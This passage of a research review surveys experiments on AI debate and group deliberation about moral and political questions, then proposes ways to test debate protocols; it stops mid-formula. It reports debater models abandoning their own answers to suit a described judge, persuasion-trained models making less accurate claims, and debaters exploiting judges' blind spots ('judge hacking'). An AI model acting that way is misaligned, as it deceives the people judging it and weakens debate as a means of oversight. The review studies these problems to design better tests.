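In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested AI debate on subjective questions. They collected 300 questions, mostly moral dilemmas, such as whether a scientist should continue a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash first gave their own answers. The researchers asked each question several times and then reworded it. If rewording changed any model's answer, they dropped the question, which left 145. A weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was the judge. Newer models have since replaced all five.

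In some of the debates, one model chose which side to defend after reading a description of the judge. The researchers wrote each description so that the judge would probably disagree with the model's own answer. For a model that put duty above retribution, for example, they described a vindictive judge who sympathised with vigilantes. All four models often abandoned their own answer after reading such a description, and rarely did so without one. The real judge had no such personality, because the researchers had told it to be objective.

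This is a problem for open debate, in which one debater is supposed to defend the answer it would have given anyway. A debater that knows something about the judge may choose its side based more on the judge than on the question. In the case of the man with the heart medication, a debater that expects the judge to care about privacy may defend secrecy for that reason alone. Having an opponent didn't reliably prevent this. Claude and Gemini changed sides more often as consultants, when nobody would contradict them, but the two OpenAI models did so more often in debates.

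### The second speaker and the stronger debater

Carro and colleagues also compared two ways of taking turns. In simultaneous debate, both debaters write each turn without seeing what the other is writing. In sequential debate, the second debater reads the first one's argument before replying and has the last word. Each pair of models held 290 sequential debates, so a judge with no bias towards speaking order would have picked the second speaker about 145 times. In five of the six pairs, the second speaker won significantly more often than that.

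Simultaneous turns remove this advantage, but better debaters still win more often. Although each model argued both sides of every question, o3 had a win rate of 80% against Gemini 2.0 Flash, 69% against GPT-4o and 61% against Claude Sonnet 4. If value questions have correct answers, a judge who sides with the more skilful debater will not reliably pick them.

Most of the time, though, the judge's verdict didn't depend on the debaters' skill. The judge decided each question 24 times in simultaneous debates, with different debaters defending each side, and gave its more frequent answer 84.5% of the time on average. Both results can hold only if nearly all the exceptions favoured the stronger debater. Carro and colleagues suspect that the judge's prior beliefs explain much of its consistency, but one side may instead have had the better case. They didn't ask the judge for its own answers before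 the debates, so they couldn't tell these explanations apart.

The judge was less consistent in consultancy, where it gave its more frequent answer 77.7% of the time, so a single adviser seems to have changed its answer more often than two opponents did. This resembles the finding on factual questions that a second debater mainly stops judges from giving up answers they already hold. Researchers could show that many of those factual answers were right, but questions of value have no agreed answer to check against, so the same effect could equally protect a prejudice.

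### Arguments that lose but get better ratings

All four models won more often when they defended their own answer than when they argued against it. Carro and colleagues take this to support the premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie, since a debater who argues against its own view is lying in the ordinary sense.

A simpler explanation is that some of the questions have an answer almost everyone would accept, such as whether a court judge should take a bribe or whether a personal trainer should claim false qualifications. Dropping the questions on which any model wavered probably removed many of the hard ones. If all the debaters and the debate judge oppose bribery, the debater arguing against its own view has to defend the bribe, and would usually lose even if sincerity made no difference. A comparison limited to questions on which the two debaters privately disagreed would be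 more informative.

The researchers also gave a version of GPT-5 pairs of arguments that the same model had written on the same question, one for its own view and one against. GPT-5 tended to rate the argument against the model's own view as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence, even though those arguments lost more often.

Carro and colleagues suggest that lying takes more effort and so produces more elaborate arguments, but they doubt that findings about human liars carry over to AI systems. A debater with a weak position might also need more evidence to make it plausible. Claude picked the winners and GPT-5 rated the arguments, so the two models may also have applied different standards. In any of these cases, a developer who rewarded highly rated arguments would be rewarding something different from one who rewarded wins.

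A model's view can also change during an argument. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which pairs of models took opposite sides on moral dilemmas and on whether to answer potentially unsafe requests. When asked the original question again afterwards, GPT-5 changed its stated position 54.7% of the time, DeepSeek V3.1 44.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 24.9% and the open model GPT-OSS-120B 24.4%. These models are no longer current either. In the experiment by Jang and colleagues, by contrast, no agent with an assigned side switched. The two experiments' designs differ too much to tell why the results differ, but a researcher who wants to know whether a debater is sincere should ask for its view before the debate as well as after it.

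### Which model gives way?

Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, studied disagreements without a judge. Each model gave a verdict on a dilemma with an explanation, read the other's, and could then revise its own. The dilemmas came from "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The study used the 1,000 posts that most divided the forum's commenters. A model could blame the post's author, the other person, both or neither, or ask for more information. The exchange ended when the models agreed or after four rounds.

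The three models were GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all since superseded. When both models in a pair answered at the same time, they agreed immediately on between half and two thirds of the dilemmas. The table shows the share of all 1,000 dilemmas on which each model then changed its first verdict.

| Pair | Revisions by the first model | Revisions by the second model | Never agreed |
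|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT | 28.2% | 3.1% | 9.4% |
| Claude and Gemini | 34.1% | 33.3% | 11.5% |
| GPT and Gemini | 0.6% | 41.2% | 17.4% |

GPT revised its verdict in only six of its 1,000 exchanges with Gemini. The two agreed at once on 53.6% of the dilemmas, and Gemini changed its verdict in nearly nine out of ten of the rest. In the first round, GPT judged the dilemma's author to be in the right in about 80% of cases, while Gemini did so in about half and blamed the author in a third. Authors whose cases went to this pair therefore benefited, because the more lenient model rarely changed its verdict. Nothing in the results suggests that GPT kept its verdicts because its reasons were better.

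#### When the models take turns

When the models answered one after the other, how often they agreed depended on which went first. If Claude answered first, they agreed in the first round almost 90% of the time, compared with 66% when neither could see the other's answer. GPT almost never gave up a verdict it had already stated, but it readily adopted Claude's if it had not yet stated its own. When GPT went first, they agreed in the first round only about 40% of the time. Claude was apparently more likely to disagree with GPT after reading GPT's verdict than when answering independently.

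With three models, the speaking order could change the overall results as well. When GPT went first and Claude third, the group judged the author to be in the right in more than 70% of dilemmas. That effect disappeared when Claude went second.

To separate these tendencies, Sachdeva and van Nuenen fitted a statistical model. In slightly simplified form, it is

log-odds of a verdict = *b* + *α* × *s* + *γ* × *n*

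Here *b* combines the AI model's general preference for that verdict with the features of the dilemma. The number *s* is 1 if the AI model gave the same verdict in the previous round and 0 otherwise, and *n* is how many other models have already given that verdict in the current round. A large *α* means that a model sticks to its own verdict, and a large *γ* means that it follows others. (The full version also counts verdicts from earlier rounds.)

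One earlier vote for a verdict in the same round multiplied GPT's odds of choosing that verdict by 9.2. A 20% chance of choosing it would rise to about 70% after another model had voted for it. The multiplier was 5.2 for Gemini and only 1.03 for Claude. GPT also had the strongest tendency to repeat its own verdict, with a multiplier of 8.3, compared with 4.4 for Claude and 2.8 for Gemini.

Sachdeva and van Nuenen call the tendency to follow others conformity, but their estimate combines conformity with persuasion, because every verdict came with an explanation that might have contained a good reason. Persuasion can't easily account for GPT's behaviour, though. When both models answered at once, GPT read Claude's explanation a round later and hardly ever changed its verdict. The same kind of explanation had very different effects depending on whether GPT had already given a verdict.

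Their analysis of values is more encouraging. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled each explanation with up to five values from a list of 48, such as personal autonomy or empathy. When two models started out disagreeing but eventually agreed, the overlap between the values in their explanations rose by 30% to 60%, compared with 6% to 17% when they never agreed. Verdicts and stated reasons therefore tended to change together, as they should if the models were responding to reasons, but a model that copies another's verdict may also copy its vocabulary. The labels are also rough, since a human labeller's choices overlapped with Gemini's by only 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1.

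Instructions changed the models' behaviour but didn't remove the differences between them. All three models revised their verdicts more often when told to value consensus as much as correctness, but they tended to move to different verdicts, so they didn't agree more often.

### Moral verdicts that change without an argument

A changed verdict is weak evidence that an argument had an effect if the model often changes its verdict anyway. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) measured how often verdicts change without an argument, using 2,939 posts from the same forum and four models that are no longer current (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B). Repeating the identical question changed the verdict 4% to 13% of the time, depending on the model. Trivial edits, such as changing the weather in the story, changed verdicts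 about as often (7.5%). Retelling the story from another point of view, or without the forum's jargon, changed 24.3% of verdicts.

How the researchers asked for the verdict mattered most. In one version the model gave its verdict before explaining it, in another it explained first, and in a third the instructions appeared in a different place. Any two versions produced the same verdict only 67.6% of the time. Disagreement would probably be less common in ordinary use, because the sample contained equal numbers of four kinds of verdict, including ones the models usually give less often. But if a third of an AI judge's verdicts changed after a moral debate, that change could be no larger than the effect of asking for the explanation first.

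Some of the edits resemble moves a debater might make. The models were more likely to blame the author when an edit added that most people the author had talked to thought the author had overreacted. That sentence gives other people's opinions without any reasons, so the shift is close to pure conformity. Adding a line in which authors defended their own conduct often backfired.

### Group discussions that read well

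Flechtner tested whether discussion improves AI systems' reasoning about policy, using the Deliberative Reason Index (DRI), which scores how closely a group's agreement on reasons matches its agreement on policies. In each discussion, five AI agents spent two rounds on one of 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies, and completed the assembly's survey before and after. The models came from the GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2 Thinking families, and their developers have since released newer ones. Most groups were copies of one model, but two of the 11 set-ups mixed families.

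Each set-up ran five times on every topic under three conditions, for a total of 1,980 runs. In the first, the agents answered the survey twice and did nothing else. In the second, they received a basic instruction to deliberate. In the third, the instruction also told them to give reasons, respect one another, consider the common good and avoid premature consensus.

| | AI groups | Human groups |
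|---|---|---|
| Transcript quality (AQuA, 0 to 4) | 2.94 | 2.98 |
| Change in DRI | +0.029 | +0.099 |
| Diversity of views before discussion | 6.5 | 18.8 |
| Diversity of views after discussion | 6.8 | 17.6 |

(The first row combines both discussion conditions for the AI groups. The other rows use the detailed instruction.)

The AI groups and the citizens at the EuroPolis poll scored about the same on AQuA, the automated transcript score, although the human scores varied more than three times as much. Judged by AQuA alone, the AI groups would have looked like competent deliberators. According to Flechtner, their transcripts contained many reasons and much mutual acknowledgement but little real disagreement. When agents appeared to differ, they were usually developing different parts of a shared position.

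The small gain in DRI has weak statistical support. *Can LLMs deliberate?*, the paper that introduces the benchmark, reports a *p*-value of 0.005 for the detailed instruction. But results varied widely across the 12 topics, and a confidence interval that allows for this variation runs from −0.004 to 0.076, so the true average effect could be zero. With the basic instruction, the gain was even smaller and not statistically significant.

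The gap between AI systems and people is uncertain too. The interval for the human gain runs from 0.026 to 0.196 and overlaps the one for the AI groups. The human figure is also a simple change between two surveys, whereas the AI figure is the change minus that in groups that never talked. The results support saying that the AI groups improved little, but data on more topics are needed to show that they improved only about a third as much as people.

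Flechtner reports that discussion helped most with concrete local questions. The largest gain, about 0.24, was on what to do about a bridge in Fremantle, Australia. Scores fell on more ethically contested topics, including healthcare reform in Switzerland and begging in the Swedish city of Uppsala. Flechtner calls the results for single topics only suggestive, and each topic had its own survey, which could account for part of the pattern. If the pattern holds, it would be a problem for AI debate about values, because discussion would fail where people most need it.

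The lack of diversity is much clearer. Even the groups that mixed model families began with only about half the diversity of the human groups, partly because Flechtner set the models' randomness to its minimum to make the results reproducible. Human views moved closer together during discussion, while the AI agents' views moved slightly apart. Flechtner treats this as a reversal of the human pattern, but it may mean less than that, because agents that start so close together have little room to converge.

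#### Giving the agents different values

Flechtner then tried to add the missing diversity in a pilot with 60 discussions, three topics and two models. For each topic, a program sorted the citizens' survey answers into five clusters. A language model turned each cluster into a description of someone's values, and each of the five agents received one. Each agent was instructed to adopt the described viewpoint consistently in both the survey and the discussion.

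Diversity jumped to 27.7, well above the human level. Uneven cluster sizes help explain why. On one topic the clusters contained 1, 2, 2, 10 and 14 people, so a single unusual citizen had as much weight in the AI group as the 14 people in the largest cluster.

With the extra diversity, the index fell by 0.058, a change that could easily be due to chance. Agreement on considerations rose by 0.066, while agreement on policies stayed about the same. Among the citizens, both had risen, and agreement on policies had risen more. Flechtner concludes that AI agents tend to adjust their values to suit the policies they already prefer, whereas people do the reverse.

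That conclusion goes beyond the results. If the agents had been fitting their reasons to their policies, the two would have become more consistent and the index should have risen, but it didn't. The instruction to hold a viewpoint consistently may also have discouraged them from changing their policies. The pilot does show that giving AI agents a wide range of opinions isn't enough to produce the change that researchers observe in citizens.

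#### Single models compared with citizens

Flechtner also draws on a 2025 study in which Kreia Umbelino and Veri compared 54 AI models with 526 citizens who had taken part in 24 deliberations. Each model answered the same survey as the citizens, and the researchers calculated how consistently its reasons and policies related to theirs. On this measure, the models averaged 0.18 and the citizens 0.34. Citizens scored higher in 19 of the 24 cases, and newer or larger models didn't reliably score higher.

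The models varied a good deal around these averages, and 31 of the 54 performed about as well as citizens overall. The citizens had an advantage because they had already deliberated, while the models answered without any discussion or transcript. A low score may only mean that a model connects reasons and policies differently from this group of citizens, but not necessarily badly.

### AI judges who take sides where people are divided

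Unlike the group discussions, an AI debate needs a judge to pick a winner. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) examined how AI judges treat questions that divide people. The researchers assembled ten sets of questions, including moral dilemmas, political controversies, social norms and matters of taste, such as whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music. Where they had data on people's answers, they mostly kept questions on which no more than 70% gave the same answer.

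The experiments tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Mistral 7B and two sizes of Llama 3.1 in different roles. All five models have long since been superseded. When asked directly, a model could agree, disagree or call the question debatable. As a judge, it compared two written answers and could declare a tie. In the debate condition, two copies of a model argued for three rounds, and then a third copy judged.

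The models often called questions debatable when asked directly, but they declared far fewer ties when they compared two answers side by side. On moral dilemmas, political controversies and matters of taste, ties after debates were also less common than "debatable" answers to direct questions. There were a few exceptions. For example, the smaller Llama model was more neutral about cultural norms after a debate.

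Radharapu and colleagues infer that the models' neutrality is partly a facade. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the two roles involve different questions. A person can think one side argued better and still regard the question as open, just as a teacher can give one essay a higher mark without accepting its conclusion. The researchers also accept that a model shouldn't be neutral about everything that divides people.

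The difference still matters for training. Suppose 60 people in 100 would keep the man's secret and 40 would tell his wife. If an AI judge picks secrecy in every debate, the debaters learn that arguing for telling her always loses, and the reward doesn't reflect the views of the 40. Radharapu and colleagues found evidence of this kind of mismatch. On the questions for which they had human answers, the judges that took sides most consistently were also the furthest from the distribution of people's answers.

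They also report that judges kept their initial stance whichever models debated, which would mean that the arguments had little effect. Their evidence is that each judge declared ties about equally often with different debaters. But a judge could do so and still change which side it preferred, so the tie rates only weakly support the claim. The claim does agree with the consistent verdicts that Carro and colleagues found.

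### What AI conversations do to people's political views

None of these experiments asked a person to judge two AI debaters on a value question. Carro and colleagues name human judges as a next step, but when members of the group later recruited human judges, they left out subjective questions. The closest human evidence comes from people who talked to a single AI system about politics.

In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) used a standard from Deliberative Polls in place of agreed answers. They took 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023. Just over half concerned how chatbots should behave, and some concerned taxes, benefits, voting or energy, such as paying every adult $1,000 a month. They recruited 4,088 Americans to each chat with one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1.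 Developers have since replaced most of these models. Three quarters of the participants discussed a set of proposals, and the rest talked about travel.

The discussions lasted about ten minutes on average, and 44% of participants said their discussion had changed their views. The chatbots tended to shift support for a proposal in the same direction as the Deliberative Poll had. This link was statistically significant for both the political proposals and those about chatbots, and it was absent among people who had talked about travel. By Fishkin's standard of informed judgement, this result counts in favour of the chatbots.

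The benchmark is limited because, as Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge, a conversation with a chatbot may move opinion in the same direction as a poll by quite different means. A poll's organisers also choose its briefing materials. If those materials reflect mainstream expert opinion, a chatbot that had learned the same opinion would push people the same way, even if that opinion were mistaken. Moving people in the opposite direction is not necessarily a failure either, since the chatbot might have given them better information. For these reasons Hewitt and colleagues advise developers against using the benchmark as a training target.

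The chatbots also did not narrow the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' average answers, as the original polls had. On a scale from 0 to 10, the gap shrank by 0.31 points in the polls but barely changed (+0.03) after the AI conversations. Opinions overall became slightly more spread out, though not clearly more than among the people who discussed travel. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may flatter users where a fellow citizen would disagree, but they did not test this. AI debate would at least ensure that the judge heard an opposing case.

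Participants' impressions of the conversation poorly predicted how much it changed their opinions. They rated GPT-5 as less accurate, compelling and enjoyable than most of the other models, yet the six models changed opinions to a similar degree.

#### When the AI system is trying to persuade

Unlike debaters, the chatbots in that experiment had no instruction to persuade anyone. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) studied deliberate persuasion with nearly 77,000 people in Britain, 19 models and 707 political issues. Training a model to persuade raised its effect on opinions by as much as 51%, and instructions about how to argue raised it by as much as 27%. Both had larger effects than using a larger model or tailoring arguments to the listener. The most effective approach was to supply many factual claims.

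The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. This is a serious fault by Fishkin's standard, because people changed their minds in response to apparent information that was partly false. Training debaters on a judge's verdicts could have the same effect. However, these participants heard only one side, and in a debate an opponent might expose the false claims.

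#### Does endorsement show that people found common ground?

The best-known experiment on AI and group deliberation used an AI system as the mediator. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler et al., 2024) describes this system, the "Habermas Machine", built at Google DeepMind. Members of a small group each write down their opinion on a political question. The system drafts several group statements, predicts how each member would rank them, and presents the one with the most predicted support. After members criticise the statement, the system revises it. In experiments with more than 5,000 people in Britain, participants generally preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators.

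Flechtner objects that endorsement is the wrong test. People may approve of a statement because they have understood each other's reasons, or because its wording is acceptable to everyone and doesn't address their differences. In the medication case, a whole group might endorse "The assistant should take both trust and safety seriously" and be no closer to deciding whether the assistant should tell the wife. Flechtner says the original result fits both explanations, without calling it wrong, and suggests using the DRI to tell them apart.

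Another of Flechtner's criticisms is less persuasive. He argues that AI models struggle to rank policies coherently themselves, which casts doubt on a system that relies on predicted rankings. But predicting how people will rank a statement is a different task from forming a coherent view, and Tessler and colleagues trained their system on people's actual ratings.

Supporters can also point out that Tessler and colleagues measured more than endorsement. Participants' positions moved closer together after the mediated process, but not when people only exchanged opinions. The revised statements also incorporated criticisms from the minority. Proponents of such systems, including Hélène Landemore, hope that they could bring the quality of small-group deliberation to many more people.

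These results show that more than the wording changed, but not why people's positions converged. Members might have been persuaded by each other's reasons, or they might have moved towards a statement because a seemingly neutral system presented it as the group's view. The second would be conformity, which a measure of agreement can't distinguish from persuasion.

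## How could a debate protocol for value questions be tested?

No single measure can show that a debate improved a judge's conclusion on a value question, but an experiment that combines several measures can test whether something other than improvement explains a change in that conclusion. Many of the methods it needs are established, including surveys before and after the debate, random assignment and swapped speaking order. Combining them to test AI debates about values is still a proposal.

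Li and colleagues' experiment on chatbots and self-reflection is a useful precedent. Besides scoring transcripts, they asked participants how certain they were and how well they understood the policy and their opponents. But they first asked these questions after the preparation, so they couldn't measure what the preparation changed. Researchers testing debate should ask judges all their questions once before the judges read any material.

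### What each measure can contribute

| Measure and status | What it scores | Needed before | Needed after | What it can detect | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discourse Quality Index (established) | Transcript | Nothing | The transcript | Missing reasons, scorn, ignored objections | Debaters can imitate good manners |
| The same codes applied to a judge's explanation (proposal) | Judge | Nothing | A written explanation | Whether the judge answers the losing side's best argument | The judge may have decided on other grounds |
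| Factual test (established) | Judge | Quiz | Same quiz | Learning | Accurate beliefs don't settle the value question |
| Deliberative Reason Index (established) | Panel | Ratings of considerations, ranking of options | Same survey | Whether agreement on reasons came to match agreement on options | Shared mistakes and some conformity can raise it |
| Single-peakedness (established) | Panel | Ranking of options | Same ranking | Agreement on what the choice is about | Campaigners can produce it |
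| Ratings of strong and weak arguments (established for moral dilemmas) | Judge | Ratings for both sides | Same ratings | Whether the judge responds to quality or to side | Someone has to grade the arguments |
| Swapped order and style (established for factual debates) | Groups of judges | Random assignment | Verdicts | Influence of presentation | A verdict that never moves may be a prejudice |
| Answers to related cases (proposal for value debates) | Judge | Several cases | Same cases and a new one | Coherence | Prejudices can be coherent |

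Flechtner also mentions another tool from deliberation research, the Listening Quality Index, which scores how well people listen. It would suit judges who discuss a debate with each other, but not debaters with assigned answers.

Flechtner (2026) combines transcript quality, the Deliberative Reason Index (DRI) and the diversity of participants' starting views into one test. A group has to pass on all three, though passing doesn't prove that it deliberated. The same rule suits a debate protocol with a panel of judges, except that transcript quality then measures the debaters, while the other two measures apply to the panel.

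Using many measures makes a false positive more likely. If the protocol has no effect and researchers test ten independent measures at the 5% level, the chance that at least one looks significant is about 40%. Researchers should therefore publicly name one main outcome before they collect data, as *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* did.

### Separating the facts from the values

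Experimenters first list the claims that might change a judge's verdict and pick out those that an expert or a document could settle. In the case of the man with the heart medication, these include the danger of stopping the drug and the company's promises about confidentiality. Judges answer questions about these claims before and after the debate, as participants in a Deliberative Poll do.

A further proposal is to ask judges for conditional verdicts before and after the debate. Each judge says what the assistant should do if stopping the drug adds one percentage point to the man's risk of dying this year, and what it should do if stopping adds ten. Suppose a judge would keep the secret if the added risk is one point but tell the wife if it is ten. The judge at first believes the figure is one, but after the debate believes it is ten and wants to tell her. If both conditional answers are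 unchanged, the judge has applied the same values to a new fact. If the judge would now tell her even for an added risk of one point, the new figure can't fully explain the changed verdict.

Some claims mix fact and value. Whether the man is "competent" to refuse treatment depends partly on a medical assessment and partly on how much understanding a person needs before others must respect his choice. Experimenters can put the medical part in the quiz and the rest among the considerations.

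### Recording reasons beforehand

Before the debate, judges privately complete the DRI survey, in which they rank at least five options. The researchers should finish the survey's list of considerations before they see any of the debaters' arguments.

Taking a long survey before the debate may itself make judges think harder, so a random group of judges should take only the survey after the debate. If their final answers differ from those of judges who took both surveys, part of the apparent effect of debate comes from the first survey.

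### Five conditions to compare

| Condition | What the judge receives | What a comparison with debate can show |
|---|---|---|
| No help | Unrelated reading of the same length | Whether debate does more than time and repeated questions |
| Neutral briefing | The debate's facts and arguments in plain prose | Whether the contest adds anything to the content |
| Consultancy | One AI system argues for an assigned option and answers questions | Whether an opponent helps |
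| AI debate | Two AI systems argue for opposing options | – |
| Collaborative discussion | Two AI systems without assigned sides look for the point on which the choice depends | Whether opposition helps or gets in the way |

The surveys can be used in all five conditions, but transcript scores can't, because there is no argument to score when the judge gets no help, and a consultant has no opponent to answer.

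Most debate experiments have relied on comparing debate with consultancy. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, consider consultancy too easy to beat. A judge who always hears both sides will do better than one who hears only the wrong side half the time. In their small experiment with 100 school mathematics questions, consultancy rewarded honesty less than giving the judge no help. The judge was GPT-4o-mini, since superseded, but the lesson about baselines doesn't depend on the model. The briefing is the hardest comparison for debate because it contains the same arguments without anyone trying to win.

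For these comparisons, researchers need nearly 400 judges in each condition, or about 2,000 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 60% support for an option. They also need more than one case, since a result from the heart medication case may not hold for cases about other secrets, let alone for other value questions.

### Swapping sides, order and style

If two different models debate, each should argue for secrecy in half the debates and for telling the wife in the other half. Each side should also speak first in half the debates. AI judges in an earlier experiment tended to favour the second speaker, but people may do the opposite. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, human judges of detective stories were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. However, the study used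 only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order, so the two in which the truthful side spoke first may have been easier. Experimenters can avoid this problem by running each case in both orders.

The study's main experiment offers a method that works without an answer key. The researchers generated debates with an AI model, then rewrote one side's later speeches. They used specialist jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or an early emphasis on favourable information. In some versions they rewrote the speeches of the side that was right, and in others those of the side that was wrong. Each of the 369 participants judged one debate. Researchers can estimate the influence of style as

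influence = ½ × (support for A when A uses the tactic − support for A when B uses it)

In the study, the influence was 8.6 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 2.9 to 14.2. The study was too small to show which tactics worked. The researchers also kept only rewritten debates that had moved at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric may matter less.

The same formula applies to the medication case. If 56% of judges favour secrecy when its defender uses jargon and 40% do when the opponent uses it, the influence of jargon is half the difference, or 8 points. We can tell that jargon shouldn't decide the question without knowing whether the assistant should keep the secret.

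Researchers could add a condition to test whether a checklist protects judges. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* suggests asking judges to assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments before they choose. Judges seem to need some help, since only 30% of participants correctly identified the side using a tactic. Those who did chose that side less often than the others did (48% against 63%).

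### Varying the strength of the arguments

A judge should be persuaded more by the argument than by the advocate. Legal Futures' *Groundbreaking test finds AI judges "too persuadable"* describes a test by Oisin Suttle and David Lillis, who had AI prosecutors and defenders argue over real court evidence before AI judges. Across 20 systems, the stronger advocate won between 58% and 71% of cases on average, and 90% in the most extreme contests. The results show how much the advocate can matter, but not whether stronger advocates won by finding better arguments or by presenting the same ones more skilfully.

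To separate the two, experimenters can vary the strength of the arguments while one model writes all the speeches at the same length. Varying argument strength is an established method in psychology, where one experiment found that a strong moral argument outperformed a weak one if readers had time to think. For AI debate, experimenters could reasonably have people on both sides of the question grade the arguments beforehand, without knowing which model wrote them, and keep only those that both sides grade similarly. Judges would then read one of four combinations: strong against strong, strong against weak, weak against strong, or weak against weak.

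Judges who reason well should move towards the stronger argument, whichever side it supports. If strong arguments for telling the wife move people but equally strong arguments for secrecy don't, the debate may be exploiting the judges' existing beliefs. The grading favours arguments that both camps already recognise as good, so the experiment would lose original arguments that neither camp appreciates at first.

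### Asking again weeks later

Some studies of deliberation follow participants over time, often alongside a control group that did not deliberate. As Flechtner explains, this shows whether the initial changes last and affect what people do. A test of AI debate could repeat the full survey after four weeks and add a new case. The new case might be one in which a teenager tells an assistant that he has stopped taking his epilepsy medicine, and his father asks about it.

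If judges return to their old verdicts but still remember the medical facts, the debate probably swayed them only temporarily. If their changed verdicts last and fit their answers to the new case, they seem more likely to have revised their views. Prejudices also last, so this result can only supplement the other evidence.

### One case, three explanations

Suppose 1,600 people judge the medication case, and 40% of them would tell the wife at the start. The researchers divide them at random into four groups of 400. (All the figures are invented.)

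The first group reads a debate with two points that might move them towards telling her. One is the medical fact that stopping this drug is far more dangerous than most people think. The other is a strong moral argument that she is making decisions about her own life which depend on his health. These judges also see that 14 of 20 earlier judges chose to tell her. Afterwards, 60% would tell her.

The other groups receive altered versions. One gets a plain briefing with the medical fact but no moral argument or earlier votes. Another reads the original debate but sees the votes of a different set of 20 judges, 14 of whom chose secrecy. The last group sees the original votes and the same medical fact, but gets only a weak moral argument, that couples usually share things.

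Each explanation, taken alone, predicts a different pattern of support for telling the wife.

| Version | If judges are learning | If judges are conforming | If judges are reasoning better | Invented result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full version | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Medical fact only | 60% | 40% | 40% | 50% |
| Earlier votes reversed | 60% | 20% | 60% | 54% |
| Weak moral argument | 60% | 60% | 40% | 53% |

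Most debate experiments would collect only the result in the first row, which can't distinguish between the explanations. The other rows suggest a mixture of them. The medical fact alone produces 10 of the 20 points, and weakening the moral argument removes 7. Reversing the votes removes 6, so the original votes contributed 3 if votes have equally strong effects in both directions. These three contributions add up to 20.

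This arithmetic is correct only if the influences add together. They may not, since a judge might find the moral argument convincing only after learning how dangerous it is to stop the drug. The margin of error on a difference between two groups of 400 is about 7 points, so only the effect of the medical fact is clear. Groups of 1,600 would halve that margin.

The judges' other answers would help confirm the explanation. If judges are learning, their quiz scores should rise while their conditional verdicts stay the same. If they are conforming, they can change their verdicts without changing how they rate the arguments. If they are reasoning better, even judges who still choose secrecy should rate the strong argument for telling her well above the weak one. Another group should read a strong argument for secrecy, because judges who respond only to good arguments for one side aren't reasoning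 well.

### Who should sit on the panel?

Trained debaters can exploit a single judge's blind spots, which Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) call judge hacking. They propose juries of diverse judges as a defence. Carro and colleagues describe the reasoning behind the proposal: systematic errors could let a dishonest debater win, and diversity reduces that risk if the judges don't all make the same errors.

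Suppose each of three judges is wrong on 20% of factual questions. The majority is wrong on 10.4% of questions if the judges' errors are independent, on 20% if they all err on the same questions, and on none if no two err on the same question. However, these are averages over all questions, and a debater that can steer the argument needs only one question on which most of the jury is wrong. Irving points out that developers can observe trained debaters to find out which questions they put to judges. Tests of a jury should therefore include those questions as well as typical ones.

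Independence is hard to achieve with AI judges. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimated the correlation between judges' errors in juries made up of the same model. On one benchmark, it was about 0.7 for MiniMax models and at least 0.94 for Qwen3 models. Under the paper's statistical model, if each judge is right 70% of the time, a majority vote of three judges would be right 78% of the time if their errors were independent, but only 70.4% of the time if the correlation were 0.7. Even an unlimited number of judges with that correlation would reach only about 71%. Juries that mixed models also did worse than independence would predict.

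Carro and colleagues found that discussion improved accuracy only in mixed AI panels, which gives the proposal some early support. But they didn't test voting in mixed panels, and their debaters defended fixed statements, so the debaters weren't searching for the jury's weak points.

The proposal has a deeper problem on value questions, because errors can cancel out only if there is a correct answer. If 60 people on a panel of 100 put privacy first and vote for secrecy, the majority reflects whom the organisers invited. Inviting more people who have cared for a sick spouse might reverse the result, and neither result would be a correction of the other. A diverse panel still helps because it is more likely to notice a consideration that the debaters left out. Organisers should therefore recruit people who start from different considerations, not just people of different ages and occupations,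 and include some whom the decision would affect.

The method of combining verdicts should depend on the type of question. For factual parts, the panel can vote, perhaps giving more weight to confident judges. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) lists confidence weighting and discussion among raters as research topics in *Cognitive Science*, but assumes that outputs have "some in-theory knowable ground truth quality". Without such a truth, nobody can check whether confident judges deserve more weight, and the weighting would favour people with strong convictions.

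For the parts of a question that depend on values, it is reasonable to have panel members rank the options privately before any discussion, then use the rankings to compare the options in pairs. If one option, such as urging the man to tell his wife himself, beats every other, the panel can recommend it. The organisers should also publish the split and the minority's reasons. If no option wins, or a slightly different panel would have chosen another, the organisers should report that the panel is divided instead of forcing a verdict.

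### What happens when the score becomes a reward?

A measure that works in an experiment may stop working once developers train debaters to raise it. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues offer a way to see what a protocol would reward. Their agent score difference is

ASD = log *p*(true) − log *p*(false)

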